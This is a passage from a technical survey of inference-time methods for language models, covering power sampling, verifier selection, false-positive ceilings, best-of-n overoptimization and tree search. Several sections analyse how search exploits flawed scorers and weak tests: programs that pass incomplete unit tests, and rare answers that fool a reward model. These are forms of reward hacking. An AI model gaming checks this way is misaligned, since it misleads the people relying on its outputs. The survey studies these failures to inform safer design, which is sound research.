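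| | Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| | Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| | GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Base | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| | Low temperature | 62.8 | 52.4 | 30.3 |
| | Power sampling | 70.6 | 62.2 | 31.8 |
| | GRPO | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 |

On MATH500, power sampling came within four points of GRPO for both models, which is impressive for a method that uses no training and no correct answers. However, low temperature alone accounts for 19.4 of the 25.2 points that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained, and rewriting added the other 5.8. The paper lists identical base scores for the two models on both HumanEval and GPQA, which may be a copying error, so the gains over the base model on those two benchmarks are less certain.

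Power sampling beat GRPO on HumanEval, but the GRPO models had been trained only on mathematics. A model trained with rewards for working programs would have been a fairer comparison. The largest margin, 59.8 points, was on Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, which scored 73.2 percent with power sampling and 13.4 percent after GRPO. The model had scored 21.3 percent before GRPO, so the decline during training accounts for 7.9 points of the margin.

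Power sampling has also been tested on everyday requests with no checkable answer, such as recommendations and help with emails. A GPT-4 model judged the responses against its own. Power sampling raised Qwen2.5-7B's win rate from 7.1 to 8.6 percent, while GRPO raised it to 7.6 percent. The differences are small, but they suggest that the method isn't limited to problems with a right answer.

Two rounds of rewriting per block raised MATH500 accuracy by 3 to 4 points over none, and ten rounds added at most another 3 to 4. Accuracy stayed roughly level beyond ten rounds, which could mean that the algorithm had reached the power distribution or had become stuck.

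### Whether the samplers reach their target

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) conclude in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that power sampling gets stuck. They ran Karan and Du's algorithm for 400 rounds and compared it with a hill climber, a procedure that only moves to more probable texts. As α increased, the algorithm behaved more like the hill climber, settling on one highly probable text and exploring little. Proposed and current texts tend to differ in log-probability by tens of nats, so the choice between them is rarely close and the exact value of α hardly matters.

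Faster samplers seem to have similar trouble. Ji and colleagues estimate ζ directly. At each step, their method takes eight candidate continuations and has the base model extend each one eight times. It raises the probability of each extension to the power α − 1, averages the results for each candidate, and samples among the candidates using these estimates as weights. This reduced the time per MATH500 problem from 2.5 minutes to 0.22 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with slightly higher accuracy. Talwar and colleagues object that the log-probabilities of the extensions differ by hundreds of nats, so the most probable extension determines the average.

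Ji and colleagues report scores that support the objection. On HumanEval, Qwen2.5-32B scored 79.3 percent with their sampler and 56.7 percent with Karan and Du's, at the same α. If both samplers drew from the power distribution, they would score about the same, so at least one must be drawing from something else.

A third sampler, Power-SMC, drops and copies parallel attempts much as Hwang and colleagues' method does, but it weights them by the base model's probabilities instead of estimated rewards. When Talwar and colleagues ran it with 64 attempts, the effective number of attempts fell to about eight within 64 tokens, and by the end all the attempts descended from six distinct beginnings. The likelihoods of the final samples were nearly the same at α = 1.5, 2 and 4, although the power distribution changes a great deal over that range.

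If these methods don't sample from the power distribution, something else must explain their success. Talwar and colleagues suggest that they simply select probable text. To test this, they tried best-of-n, which draws n outputs and returns the one with the highest score. Their score was the base model's own log-probability, and they drew the outputs at low temperature. In another variant, they ran 16 attempts side by side and, every 64 tokens, kept the four most probable and copied them. The results for the base model Qwen2.5-7B were:

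| Method | MATH500 (%) | GPQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 39.0 | 28.6 |
| Low temperature | 63.1 | 31.4 |
| Best-of-n, total log-probability | 62.6 | 32.2 |
| Best-of-n, average log-probability per token | 67.2 | 32.2 |
| Keeping the best 4 of 16 every 64 tokens | 70.0 | 29.7 |
| Power-SMC | 70.6 | 31.9 |

Periodic selection recovered nearly all of Power-SMC's gain on MATH500. On GPQA, where one question is worth half a point, no method clearly beat low-temperature sampling. The table does not include Karan and Du's sampler, and the evidence that plain best-of-n can match it is weaker. Ji and colleagues chose the most probable of 32 finished answers from the same model and reached 65.0 percent on MATH500, compared with 70.6 percent for Karan and Du's method. Selecting for likelihood seems to explain most of the benefit, but it works better during generation than only at the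 end.

### Longer answers and harder problems

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* tested Karan and Du's method on newer models and harder problems, with answers of up to 8,192 tokens. In the table, greedy decoding means always taking the most probable next token.

| Benchmark | Model | Greedy (%) | Ordinary sampling (%) | Power sampling (%) | Reinforcement-trained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B | 71.8 | 71.1 | 73.5 | 84.4 |
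| | Qwen3-8B | 74.6 | 76.0 | 78.5 | 89.3 |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | 46.8 | 46.2 | 49.7 | 59.3 |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen3-4B | 16.7 | 10.0 | 9.6 | 23.1 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 20.0 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B | 13.3 | 9.6 | 13.8 | 22.9 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 23.3 | 20.8 | 20.4 | 26.3 |

On MATH-500, power sampling gained between 2.4 and 3.5 points over ordinary sampling and remained about 10 points behind reinforcement training. The gain looks much smaller than Karan and Du's 25 points partly because ordinary sampling here already used a temperature of 0.6 and discarded improbable tokens, which made the baseline stronger.

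AIME scores did not improve consistently. The one clear improvement over ordinary sampling, for Qwen3-4B on the 2025 problems, only matched greedy decoding. Each AIME set has just 30 problems, so differences of a few points mean little, but the trained models score much higher in every row. By contrast, letting the trained model choose about 4 percent of the tokens recovered most of its advantage.

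The long answers also failed more often. On AIME, the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2 to 22.4 percent under power sampling, and the share that ended in repetition from 6.7 to 13.1 percent. Repetition is a risk for a method that favors probable text, because a phrase becomes a very probable continuation once the model has repeated it several times.

The results also cast some doubt on Karan and Du's finding that power sampling, unlike GRPO, keeps the base model's coverage over many samples. With Qwen3-4B and eight samples per problem, power sampling solved 400 of the MATH-500 problems at least once, while ordinary sampling solved 408. Power sampling solved two problems that ordinary sampling missed, but missed ten that ordinary sampling solved. The loss is small, but power sampling's better single-sample score evidently came from more reliably solving problems that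 ordinary sampling could already solve.

### Sharpening one problem at a time

Voting and power sampling both raise accuracy, but voting among sharpened samples can turn a correct vote wrong, even when sharpening increases the total probability of correct solutions. Suppose a model has three correct solutions with a probability of 10 percent each, all reaching the same answer, and one wrong solution with a probability of 15 percent. The remaining probability is spread evenly over 55 other solutions, each with a different wrong answer. A large vote picks the correct answer, which has 30 percent of the probability. Sharpening with α = 4 leaves the 55 minor solutions with almost no probability and raises the correct answer to 37 percent, but it also raises the leading wrong answer to 63 percent, so the wrong answer wins the vote.

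Yang and colleagues found this pattern in practice. They drew eight samples per problem from each of three recent models and weighted each vote by p(x)³, which imitates voting among samples from the power distribution with α = 4. Accuracy was lower than with equal votes in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark. In the worst case, a small Nemotron model fell from 34.1 to 15.7 percent on a set of olympiad problems, below the 21.5 percent it scored with a single sample. The log-probabilities of long answers can differ so much that one sample may carry nearly all the weight, and the vote then simply selects the most probable answer. The models were not purely imitative, but the mechanism does not depend on how a model was trained.

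One remedy is to weight samples by their rank in likelihood and cap the extra weight the top ones can receive. It removed the large losses, and its best gain over an equal vote was 1.5 points.

A fixed α also suits some problems better than others. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, derive how the chance of a correct answer, P, changes with α on a given problem:

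dP/dα = P · (1 − P) · δ

Here δ is the average log-probability of correct answers minus that of incorrect answers, both measured under the current power distribution. More sharpening helps only while correct answers are, on average, more probable than incorrect ones. As α grows very large, P depends on whether the single most probable answer is correct. Sharpening can therefore help at first and then do harm. In a test on 20 MATH500 problems, one problem needed α = 16 for its best result, while another already reached perfect accuracy at α = 2.

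Measuring δ requires knowing which answers are correct, so Xiao and colleagues use agreement among samples as a stand-in. Their method draws a batch of samples, then raises α if the answers with the most votes tend to have higher log-probabilities and lowers it if they tend to have lower ones. It then takes a majority vote among the samples drawn at the final α.

With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this scored 81.4 percent on MATH500, against 78.5 percent for GRPO. They label the score pass@1, but it comes from a vote among many samples, while the GRPO figure comes from one. A plain vote among 16 unsharpened samples had already reached 78.9 percent in tests by Ji and colleagues, so the adaptive α probably accounts for only a small part of the improvement.

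### What power sampling optimizes

Power sampling turns out to share its target with a particular kind of reinforcement training. If the reward is the model's own log-probability, r(x) = log p(x), the optimum of training with a KL penalty becomes

pᵦ(x) = p(x)^(1 + 1/β) / Z

which is the power distribution with α = 1 + 1/β. Sampling at α = 4 therefore has the same target as training a model to produce text that its original version finds probable, with β at one third.

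Talwar and colleagues used this equivalence to train models directly towards the power distribution, which avoids the problems of the samplers. An instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B improved to 78.4 percent on MATH500, compared with 76.9 percent with Power-SMC. Talwar and colleagues report no score for the base version, which collapsed into extremely short outputs. The power distribution favours short texts because every additional token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token answer has a probability of about 0.35 and a 600-token answer about 4 × 10⁻²⁸. Talwar and colleagues think the instruction-tuned model avoided this collapse because its tuning had taught it how long an answer should be. The existing samplers may therefore work on base models partly because they don't sample accurately from the power distribution.

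With a purely imitative model, the procedure maximizes how predictable an answer is as human-like text. It does not measure whether the answer is correct or what would happen if someone acted on it. Because there is no checker, a program with hard-coded test outputs does not score higher for passing the tests. But likelihood is still a proxy for what users want, and very short or repetitive outputs can score well on it without being useful.

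Power sampling also affects rare outputs differently than an outside reward does. It multiplies the probability of a text x by p(x)^(α − 1)/Z_α, where Z_α is the average of p(x)^(α − 1) under the base model. A text therefore becomes more probable only if p(x)^(α − 1) is above that average, and exceptionally rare texts become even rarer. This suits the safety argument for imitation, which relies on catastrophic plans being rare. However, a whole category of harmful output can become more frequent if the model words a harmful reply in one standard way and harmless replies in thousands of ways. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that without a reward model or human feedback, their method relies entirely on the safety of the base model.

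The lack of an outside objective also limits what these methods can find. If a base model solves a problem in only 1 percent of its samples and makes one particular mistake in 20 percent, the correct answer will lose any large vote. Power sampling would find it only if the few correct solutions were among the most probable individual texts. Otherwise, picking out the correct sample takes information that the model's probabilities do not contain.

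## Selection with a verifier, and what its errors do

A verifier supplies information that the model's own probabilities lack, such as whether a program gives the right output or a proof follows the rules of logic. But most real verifiers sometimes accept wrong answers, and drawing more samples creates more chances for this to happen.

### What each kind of verifier guarantees

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) distinguish verification, which accepts or rejects each candidate separately, from ranking, which picks the best of several. They call a verifier an oracle if it never accepts a wrong answer, and imperfect if it sometimes does.

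Their example of an oracle is a proof checker. The model writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Acceptance guarantees that the formal statement has a valid proof, but not that the statement means what its author intended. If someone formalizes a theorem about all numbers with a certain property but mistypes the property so that no number has it, the statement becomes trivially true, and the checker will accept a proof that has nothing to do with the original theorem. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) note in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* that translating ordinary mathematics into formal statements remains difficult, which limits where proof checkers can help.

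Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones, so they establish only that the program works on those inputs. One HumanEval task asks for a function that returns the positive numbers in a list. The model CodeGen-6B wrote one that also converted every number to an integer, so that 2.5 became 2. It passed because the standard tests contained only integers.

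A trained outcome scorer estimates whether a solution is correct but cannot guarantee it. An influential early example comes from *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), by Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI. They had a model write many solutions to grade-school math problems, labelled each solution by whether its final answer was correct, and trained a second model to predict the label. At inference, they returned the solution that the second model rated most likely to be correct. Developers train other scorers on people's choices between pairs of responses. These scorers predict approval, which can differ from correctness. A process verifier scores each step of a solution, so it can guide a search before the answer is complete.

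A model can also judge its own answers, which requires no extra training, but it may overlook the same errors when judging as when writing. Wang and colleagues tested whether three models could find flaws in solutions with correct final answers, and even the strongest, GPT-4o, did not do so satisfactorily. The newer judges that Taşaltı and colleagues audited also overlooked numbers altered in the middle of a solution.

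Reinforcement training often checks a model's attempts against known answers, and the skill learned from thousands of solved problems can carry over to unsolved ones. Search works on the unsolved problem itself, so it needs a verifier that can check an answer without already knowing the correct one. Search is therefore best suited to replacing training in areas such as formal proof and programming, where checking a new answer is much easier than finding it.

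### Whether the system is still imitative

Selection does not change the generator's weights, so the generator remains as imitative as before. But the user receives only the answers that the verifier selects from the generator's output. The safety argument for imitation assumes that the model writes what people would plausibly write, and that no training signal rewarded it for outcomes. Both assumptions can hold for the generator even when the combined system returns answers that people would rarely write, which it does if the verifier scores those answers highly.

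A trained scorer makes the classification harder. The scorer that Cobbe and colleagues built learned to predict labels recording which solutions succeeded, and selection applies that information to every output, so the system favours results. But neither component went through reinforcement training. The scorer learned to predict labels much as a language model learns to predict text, and nobody rewarded it for the consequences of its predictions, so one could also describe the whole system as two predictors.

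Selecting with a proof checker also favours results, even though the checker has learned nothing from data. Selection comes closest to pure imitation when a base model judges its own samples, because its verdict predicts what a human reviewer would write. Even then, the search returns an answer because the model judged it favourably, not because people would commonly write it.

The scorers used in actual experiments tend to depend on post-training. Wang and colleagues used one that Alibaba had built while post-training its Qwen2.5-Math models, and another fine-tuned from an instruction-tuned model in the same family. A developer who wanted to avoid reinforcement training altogether would have to examine how both the verifier and the generator were made. A system that combines the two is most accurately described as an imitative generator inside an optimizer whose strength depends on how many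 samples it compares.

### The ceiling set by false positives

Suppose that a model solves a problem with probability s per sample. The verifier accepts a right answer with probability t and a wrong one with probability f, the false-positive rate. A single sample is then right and accepted with probability st, and wrong and accepted with probability (1 − s)f. If the search draws until the verifier accepts something, the accepted answer is right with probability

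st / (st + (1 − s)f)

The formula does not depend on the number of samples, so a larger budget makes the verifier more likely to accept something but does not make an accepted answer more likely to be right. With at most K samples, the chance of returning a right answer is this ceiling multiplied by 1 − (1 − a)^K, where a = st + (1 − s)f is the chance that the verifier accepts any one sample.

If the model solves a problem 5 percent of the time and the verifier accepts every right answer and 5 percent of wrong ones, an accepted answer is right 51 percent of the time. With the same verifier and a model that solves the problem half the time, an accepted answer is right 95 percent of the time. The table gives the ceiling for other cases, with t = 1.

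| Success rate per sample | f = 5% | f = 1% | f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 51% | 84% | 98% |
| 1% | 17% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 9% | 50% |

Acceptance by the verifier multiplies the odds that an answer is right by t/f. At s = 5 percent the odds start at 1 to 19, and a verifier with t/f = 20 raises them to 20 to 19. To reach 95 percent reliability on a problem that the model solves 1 percent of the time, t/f must be about 1,900, so the verifier can accept at most about one wrong answer in 1,900. Search needs the most accurate verifier on problems that the model rarely solves, which are also the problems where search is most useful.

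Rejecting right answers does less damage. If f is zero, a verifier that rejects half of them only doubles the number of samples needed, so Stroebl and colleagues treat false negatives as a lesser problem. But when f is above zero, false negatives also lower the ceiling. In the 51 percent example, rejecting half of the right answers lowers it to 34 percent.

A better verifier raises the ceiling. If two checks each accept 5 percent of wrong answers and their errors are independent, 0.25 percent of wrong answers would pass both, which would raise the 51 percent in the example to 95 percent. But errors are often not independent. Two tests that use only integers will both miss a mistake in handling decimals.

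Reinforcement training with the same verifier has the same limit on any single problem, because its target pᵦ approaches the output of rejection sampling as β shrinks. Training can still do better by learning from other problems with more reliable checks.

### Programs that pass their tests

Stroebl and colleagues measured false positives on HumanEval and on MBPP, another set of short programming tasks. They used each benchmark's original tests as the verifier and a much more thorough set to check whether accepted programs were correct. They drew at least 200 samples per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

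Weaker models produced false positives at higher rates. Across several model families, the share of accepted programs that were correct rose almost linearly with a model's single-sample accuracy. For some weaker models, that share was lower than GPT-4o's single-sample accuracy, so even unlimited sampling with the original tests could not have made them as accurate as GPT-4o.

Tasks with poor tests caused most of the effect. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks, less than 90 percent of the accepted programs were correct. Stroebl and colleagues found ordinary programming errors that the tests had missed. One program failed on an empty input, another dropped duplicates when sorting, and a third was too slow for large inputs. False positives also tended to be less readable, for example because they ignored instructions on naming variables.

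A wrong program can cost more than having no program, so Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worth making. Their simplified model for Llama-3.1-8B treats 58 percent of HumanEval tasks as easy, with an 87 percent success rate per attempt, and the rest as hard, with a 13 percent success rate. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. These values give the following results if the search stops at the first accepted program:

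| Attempts allowed | Correct program returned (%) | Wrong program returned (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9 | 11.0 | 44.9 |
| 2 | 64.4 | 17.2 | 47.2 |
| 5 | 69.8 | 25.3 | 44.5 |
| No limit | 71.6 | 28.4 | 43.2 |

Each extra attempt yields more correct programs, but wrong programs soon accumulate faster. Easy tasks usually produce an accepted program within one or two attempts. Later attempts are mostly on hard tasks, where an accepted program is correct only 37 percent of the time. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, two attempts are best, even when computing power is free. If a wrong program does more than about five times as much harm, it is better not to use the model at all.

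By the same reasoning, when a wrong answer does C times as much harm as a right answer does good, accepting an answer is worthwhile only if its probability of being right is above C/(1 + C). This threshold is 50 percent at C = 1 and 80 percent at C = 4.

In Stroebl and colleagues' experiments with actual samples, the best number of attempts was often below 10. At C = 4, it was at most five for the four highlighted Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models. But for the Code Llama and Command models, false positives increased much more slowly with extra attempts, so the best number was much higher, especially when errors did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference, and they did not measure how much harm a wrong program does in any real use. Their findings are strong evidence against heavy sampling with weak tests, but provide little evidence about sampling with thorough ones.

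### Correct answers with flawed solutions

In mathematics, a verifier that checks only the final answer accepts solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. Wang and colleagues call these solutions false positives too. They matter much less to someone who wants only the answer than to someone who wants a proof or an explanation.

Wang and colleagues had people read solutions by instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models step by step. The readers marked a solution as flawed if it skipped an essential step, misused a theorem, contained a calculation error that cancelled out, or misread the problem. The problems came, in order of increasing difficulty, from the MATH benchmark, the AIME, and a collection of olympiad-level problems.

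More sampling raised accuracy both when graders checked only the answer and when they also checked the reasoning, but the gap between the two measures persisted. It appeared with best-of-n, score-weighted voting, and two kinds of tree search. On harder problems, a larger share of the solutions with correct answers had flawed reasoning. Specialization mattered more than size. On the AIME, this share was lower for the small Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B than for the general-purpose Llama-3.1-70B, which more often skipped steps or made logical errors.

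These results also lower estimates of what a perfect verifier could achieve. On the AIME, pass@n's lead over best-of-n shrank considerably when only sound solutions counted. Some of the apparent coverage from repeated sampling therefore consists of correct answers with unsound solutions, which a careful verifier would reject. The size of the correction is uncertain because the readers, like the judge that Wen and colleagues used, counted missing steps as flaws, and because none of the tested models was purely imitative.

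### Selecting the highest score

When best-of-n selects by a graded score, extra samples can make the result worse, whereas with an accept-or-reject verifier they just stop helping at the ceiling.

Suppose 90 percent of a model's answers are ordinary, with a true quality of 0.5, and 9.9 percent are good, with a true quality of 0.8. The remaining 0.1 percent are worthless, with a true quality of 0, but contain something that misleads the scorer into giving them a perfect 1.0. The scorer rates the other answers correctly.

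| Selection | Ordinary (%) | Good (%) | Worthless (%) | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 90.0 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 0.53 |
| Best of 10 | 34.9 | 64.1 | 1.0 | 0.69 |
| Best of 35 | 2.5 | 94.1 | 3.4 | 0.76 |
| Best of 1,000 | 0.0 | 36.8 | 63.2 | 0.29 |
| Best of 10,000 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.00 |

The table shows overoptimization: the proxy score keeps rising with more samples, while true quality peaks at 35 samples and then collapses. The scorer is wrong about only one answer in a thousand, so an ordinary accuracy test would probably miss the fault.

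Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) were the first to measure such curves systematically, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, released in 2022. Having people grade enough answers would have been expensive, so they used a fixed scoring model, the gold model, instead. They trained smaller proxy scorers on its labels, optimized a language model against each proxy by best-of-n or reinforcement training, and measured how the gold score changed.

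They described distance from the starting model by d, the square root of the KL divergence, and fitted a curve for the gain in gold score under each method:

- Best-of-n: R = d · (a − b · d)
- Reinforcement training: R = d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b differ between the methods and change smoothly with the size of the scorer. Selection helps more at first when a is larger, and the benefit runs out sooner when b is larger. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls back to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement curve peaks where log d = a/b − 1.

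The rise and fall is better established than the exact formulas. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested the reinforcement formula on methods that train a model directly on preferences, without a separate scorer. The formula fitted well, but a quadratic in d, the same form as the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports that reinforcement training moved further from the starting model than search did, measured by KL divergence, for the same amount of optimization and overoptimization. At a given proxy score, however, the two methods reached similar gold scores. This is evidence against the idea that search is safer simply because it leaves the weights unchanged, although the gold model was itself only a stand-in for human judgment.

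A better generator did not solve the problem, because the faults were in the scorer. Larger language models started with higher gold scores and gained less from optimization, but the gap between proxy and gold scores grew about as much as it did for smaller models.

### Why best-of-n fails when n is large

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that best-of-n can deteriorate even when the scorer is accurate on typical answers. They measured the scorer's error by ε, the root-mean-square difference between its score and the true quality over the base model's samples.

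The scorer's average error ε can be small even when its errors on rare answers are large. Suppose the scorer overrates answers that together make up 1/n of the probability, each by m, and is right about everything else. Then ε² = m²/n, so m = ε√n. If scores range from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.01, m could be 0.1 for answers that occur once in 100 samples, and 1.0 for answers that occur once in 10,000. Best-of-n will typically draw about one such answer, and will return it if the error gives it the highest score.

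The other quantity in their analysis is how well the base model covers good answers. If q is a distribution over good answers that one would like to match, they define

C = the average of q(x)/p(x) over answers x drawn from q

A large C means the base model rarely produces the answers that are likely under q. If q includes only the base model's correct answers, in their original relative proportions, C is 1/s, where s is the success rate per sample.

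For qualities between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-n falls short of q by at most about

C/n + ε√n

The first term is the risk of not drawing a good answer, which falls as n grows, and the second is the risk of drawing an overrated one, which rises. Huang and colleagues constructed problems on which best-of-n does lose about ε√n, showing that the second term is not a product of loose analysis. The right n balances the two terms, but it depends on the problem and is usually unknown to the user.

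They also proved that no method can guarantee a shortfall smaller than about ε√C. Best-of-n can come close to this limit when answers are either right or wrong and n suits the problem. When quality comes in degrees, its shortfall can stay well above the limit however many samples it draws.

### Limiting how far selection can go

Huang and colleagues' alternative applies pessimism, the principle of distrusting high scores where the scorer has had little opportunity to prove accurate. Their method samples from

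p(x) · max(0, (r̂(x) − λ)/β)

where r̂(x) is the score and λ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The search first estimates λ from a batch of samples. It then goes through the samples one at a time, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first it accepts. The weight grows linearly with the score, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially. If β is 0.1 and scores run from 0 to 1, the linear rule can make an answer roughly ten times as probable as before, and the exponential one up to about 22,000 times.

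In the earlier example, the pessimistic method with β = 0.03 returns a good answer 98.3 percent of the time and a worthless one the other 1.7 percent. Its average quality is 0.79, slightly above the best that best-of-n achieved. The KL-penalized target reaches at most 0.68, whatever the value of its β. Drawing more samples brings the pessimistic method's output closer to its target without pushing it further towards high scores, so extra samples never cause quality to collapse.

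This protection also limits how often the method returns rare good answers. With these settings, the method can raise an answer's probability by a factor of at most about 17, so it would have returned the rare top-scoring answers only 1.7 percent of the time even if they had been excellent. No method can tell a rare exploit from a rare solution using only the score and the probability, and rare solutions are what a search over an imitative model most needs to find.

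Huang and colleagues compared the two methods using the model Phi-3-Mini and four scorers, with a budget of 8,192 samples. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to the model's ordinary samples.

| Scorer (parameters) | GSM8K: best-of-n | GSM8K: pessimistic | MATH: best-of-n | MATH: pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | −5.6 | +0.9 | +3.3 | +3.4 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1 | +5.6 | +15.4 | +18.4 |
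| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1 | +12.0 | +41.7 | +41.5 |
| ArmoRM (7 billion) | +13.1 | +12.4 | +21.7 | +26.7 |

The choice of scorer mattered more than the choice of method. With the weakest scorer, picking the highest-scoring of 8,192 answers to grade-school problems was worse than taking one at random. With the better scorers, best-of-n remained far above the baseline at the same budget, and many of the differences between the methods were not statistically significant. The comparison somewhat favours the pessimistic method, because Huang and colleagues chose its best β but kept n fixed at a deliberately high value. Answers in these benchmarks are either right or wrong, and best-of-n should do well in that case according to their theory.

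### Finding the point to stop

A user could keep best-of-n and simply stop before quality declines. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, worked out where that point lies. They ranked all the base model's answers by proxy score and described each by its percentile u, from 0 to 1. The highest of n samples is below u with probability uⁿ, so the selected answer's percentile has density n·u^(n−1). If r(u) is the average true quality at percentile u, the expected quality of the selected answer is

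∫₀¹ r(u) · n · u^(n−1) du

The best n is the one at which this quantity stops rising. The HedgeTune algorithm finds it from a sample of answers whose proxy score and true quality are both known.

Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem about best-of-n that is too general. They claim that, for any bounded quality function, expected quality either moves in one direction as n grows or reverses exactly once, usually from rising to falling but possibly the other way. This would make the best n easy to find. But suppose that only answers with scores between the 50th and 60th percentiles, or between the 99th and 99.9th, are good. Best-of-n then returns a good answer 10.9 percent of the time at n = 1, 12.8 percent at n = 2, 8.1 percent at n = 7, 54 percent at n = 100 and less than 1 percent at n = 5,000. Someone who increased n until quality dropped would settle on n = 2 and miss the much better results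 near n = 100. The theorem's conclusion does hold if quality itself reverses at most once as the score rises, which may be common in practice.

They also studied two gentler forms of selection. Soft best-of-n draws n answers and picks one at random, favoring higher scores. Best-of-Poisson draws a random number of answers and returns the highest-scoring one. When scores are evenly spread, best-of-Poisson nearly matches the KL-penalized target of reinforcement training. For the same average score, its divergence from the base model is at most 0.007 nats greater than the target's. Selection that matches the target this closely is exposed to the same faults in the scorer as reinforcement training.

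One experiment used 60,000 responses to a single summarization request and a proxy score deliberately made wrong for the highest-scoring responses. Even when the score was wrong for only the top 5 percent, well-tuned soft best-of-n produced responses with about 10 percent higher true quality than ordinary best-of-n from around 50 samples onward.

Another experiment used a generator closer to an imitative model, a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters that had been through instruction tuning but no reinforcement training. Small proxy scorers were trained on preferences from a larger scorer, which also served as the measure of true quality. With some proxies, quality rose and then fell as selection became stronger, and tuning the selection strength found the peak. Other proxies disagreed with the larger scorer from the start. The generator's imitative training did not protect against their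 errors, and the best policy was not to select at all.

HedgeTune requires true quality scores, which limits its use. If these scores were easy to get, the search could select by them directly. A person or a compute-intensive judge can supply them once for calibration, but that calibration may not suit new kinds of problems.

### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, object that Huang and colleagues' method is too conservative because it holds back all unusual answers, including those that the scorer judges correctly. They instead lower the score of each answer according to how unfamiliar it looks to the scorer:

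adjusted score = r̂(x) − λ · α(x)

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty, and α(x) measures unfamiliarity. This measure is the error of a small network trained to predict the scorer's internal activity on typical answers from the generator. The error is low on answers like those and high on others. Training the network requires problems but no correct answers.

The experiments used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the generator and OASST as the main scorer, and drew n answers per problem, with n up to 512. The unfamiliarity network was trained only on problems from the GSM8K training set, so the other two benchmarks test whether it carries over to new material. Each cell shows the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

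| Benchmark | Score alone (%) | Score with penalty (%) | Penalty alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. On the other two benchmarks, ignoring the score and choosing the most familiar answer worked best, which suggests that this scorer was of little use there. The gain on those benchmarks came mainly from avoiding a bad verifier.

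The low scores are also a reason to be cautious about the results. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, a Llama-3.2-3B model scored about 46 percent on MATH-500 with one sample per problem, far above any figure in this table. The scores here may be lower because the grading program could not read many of the answers. If so, part of the collapse on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, may have happened because the scorer gave higher scores to answers in an unexpected format, rather than to bad reasoning.

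Still, the GSM8K result is a clear case of search exploiting a faulty evaluator with no change to the weights. The generator had no information about the scorer and could not adapt to it. The overrated answers were part of its ordinary variation, and selection among 512 samples picked them often enough to lower accuracy by almost eight points. The programs that passed weak tests reached the user in the same way.

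When a model exploits a fault in the verifier and earns a reward during reinforcement training, it becomes more likely to repeat the exploit, and can build on it and use it on other problems. Search doesn't change the model, so it has to find the exploit again each time, and will usually miss it if the model produces it much less often than once in n samples. Search therefore limits exploits that the model almost never produces, but gives little protection against faults that the model's ordinary mistakes already trigger.

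The penalty for unfamiliarity pulls selection back towards what the model usually writes. This does little harm on problems that the model solves often. But on a problem that it solves once in a thousand attempts, the correct solution may look as unfamiliar as an exploit, and a proof checker or a thorough set of tests would be much more useful than a cautious scorer.

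## Tree search over partial solutions

A verifier that scores only finished solutions is no help if the model almost never produces a correct one. Suppose a solution takes 500 steps, and the model gets each step right 95 percent of the time as long as the earlier steps were right. The whole solution is correct with probability 0.95⁵⁰⁰, or about 7 in a trillion. Even with a perfect verifier, repeated sampling would need about 140 billion solutions on average to find a correct one.

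If a perfect verifier checked each step as the model wrote it, as in the earlier twenty-step example, the model would need to retry only the wrong steps. It would then generate an average of 500/0.95, or about 526, steps to complete the whole solution.

Checking steps also makes the verifier's errors less damaging. If the verifier accepts every correct step and a fraction f of incorrect ones, an accepted step is correct with probability 0.95/(0.95 + 0.05f), and all 500 accepted steps must be correct for the solution to be correct.

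| Wrong steps accepted (f) | Finished solutions that are correct |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 27% |
| 1% | 77% |
| 0.1% | 97% |

To reach even 27 percent, a verifier that saw only finished solutions could accept no more than one wrong solution in 50 billion.

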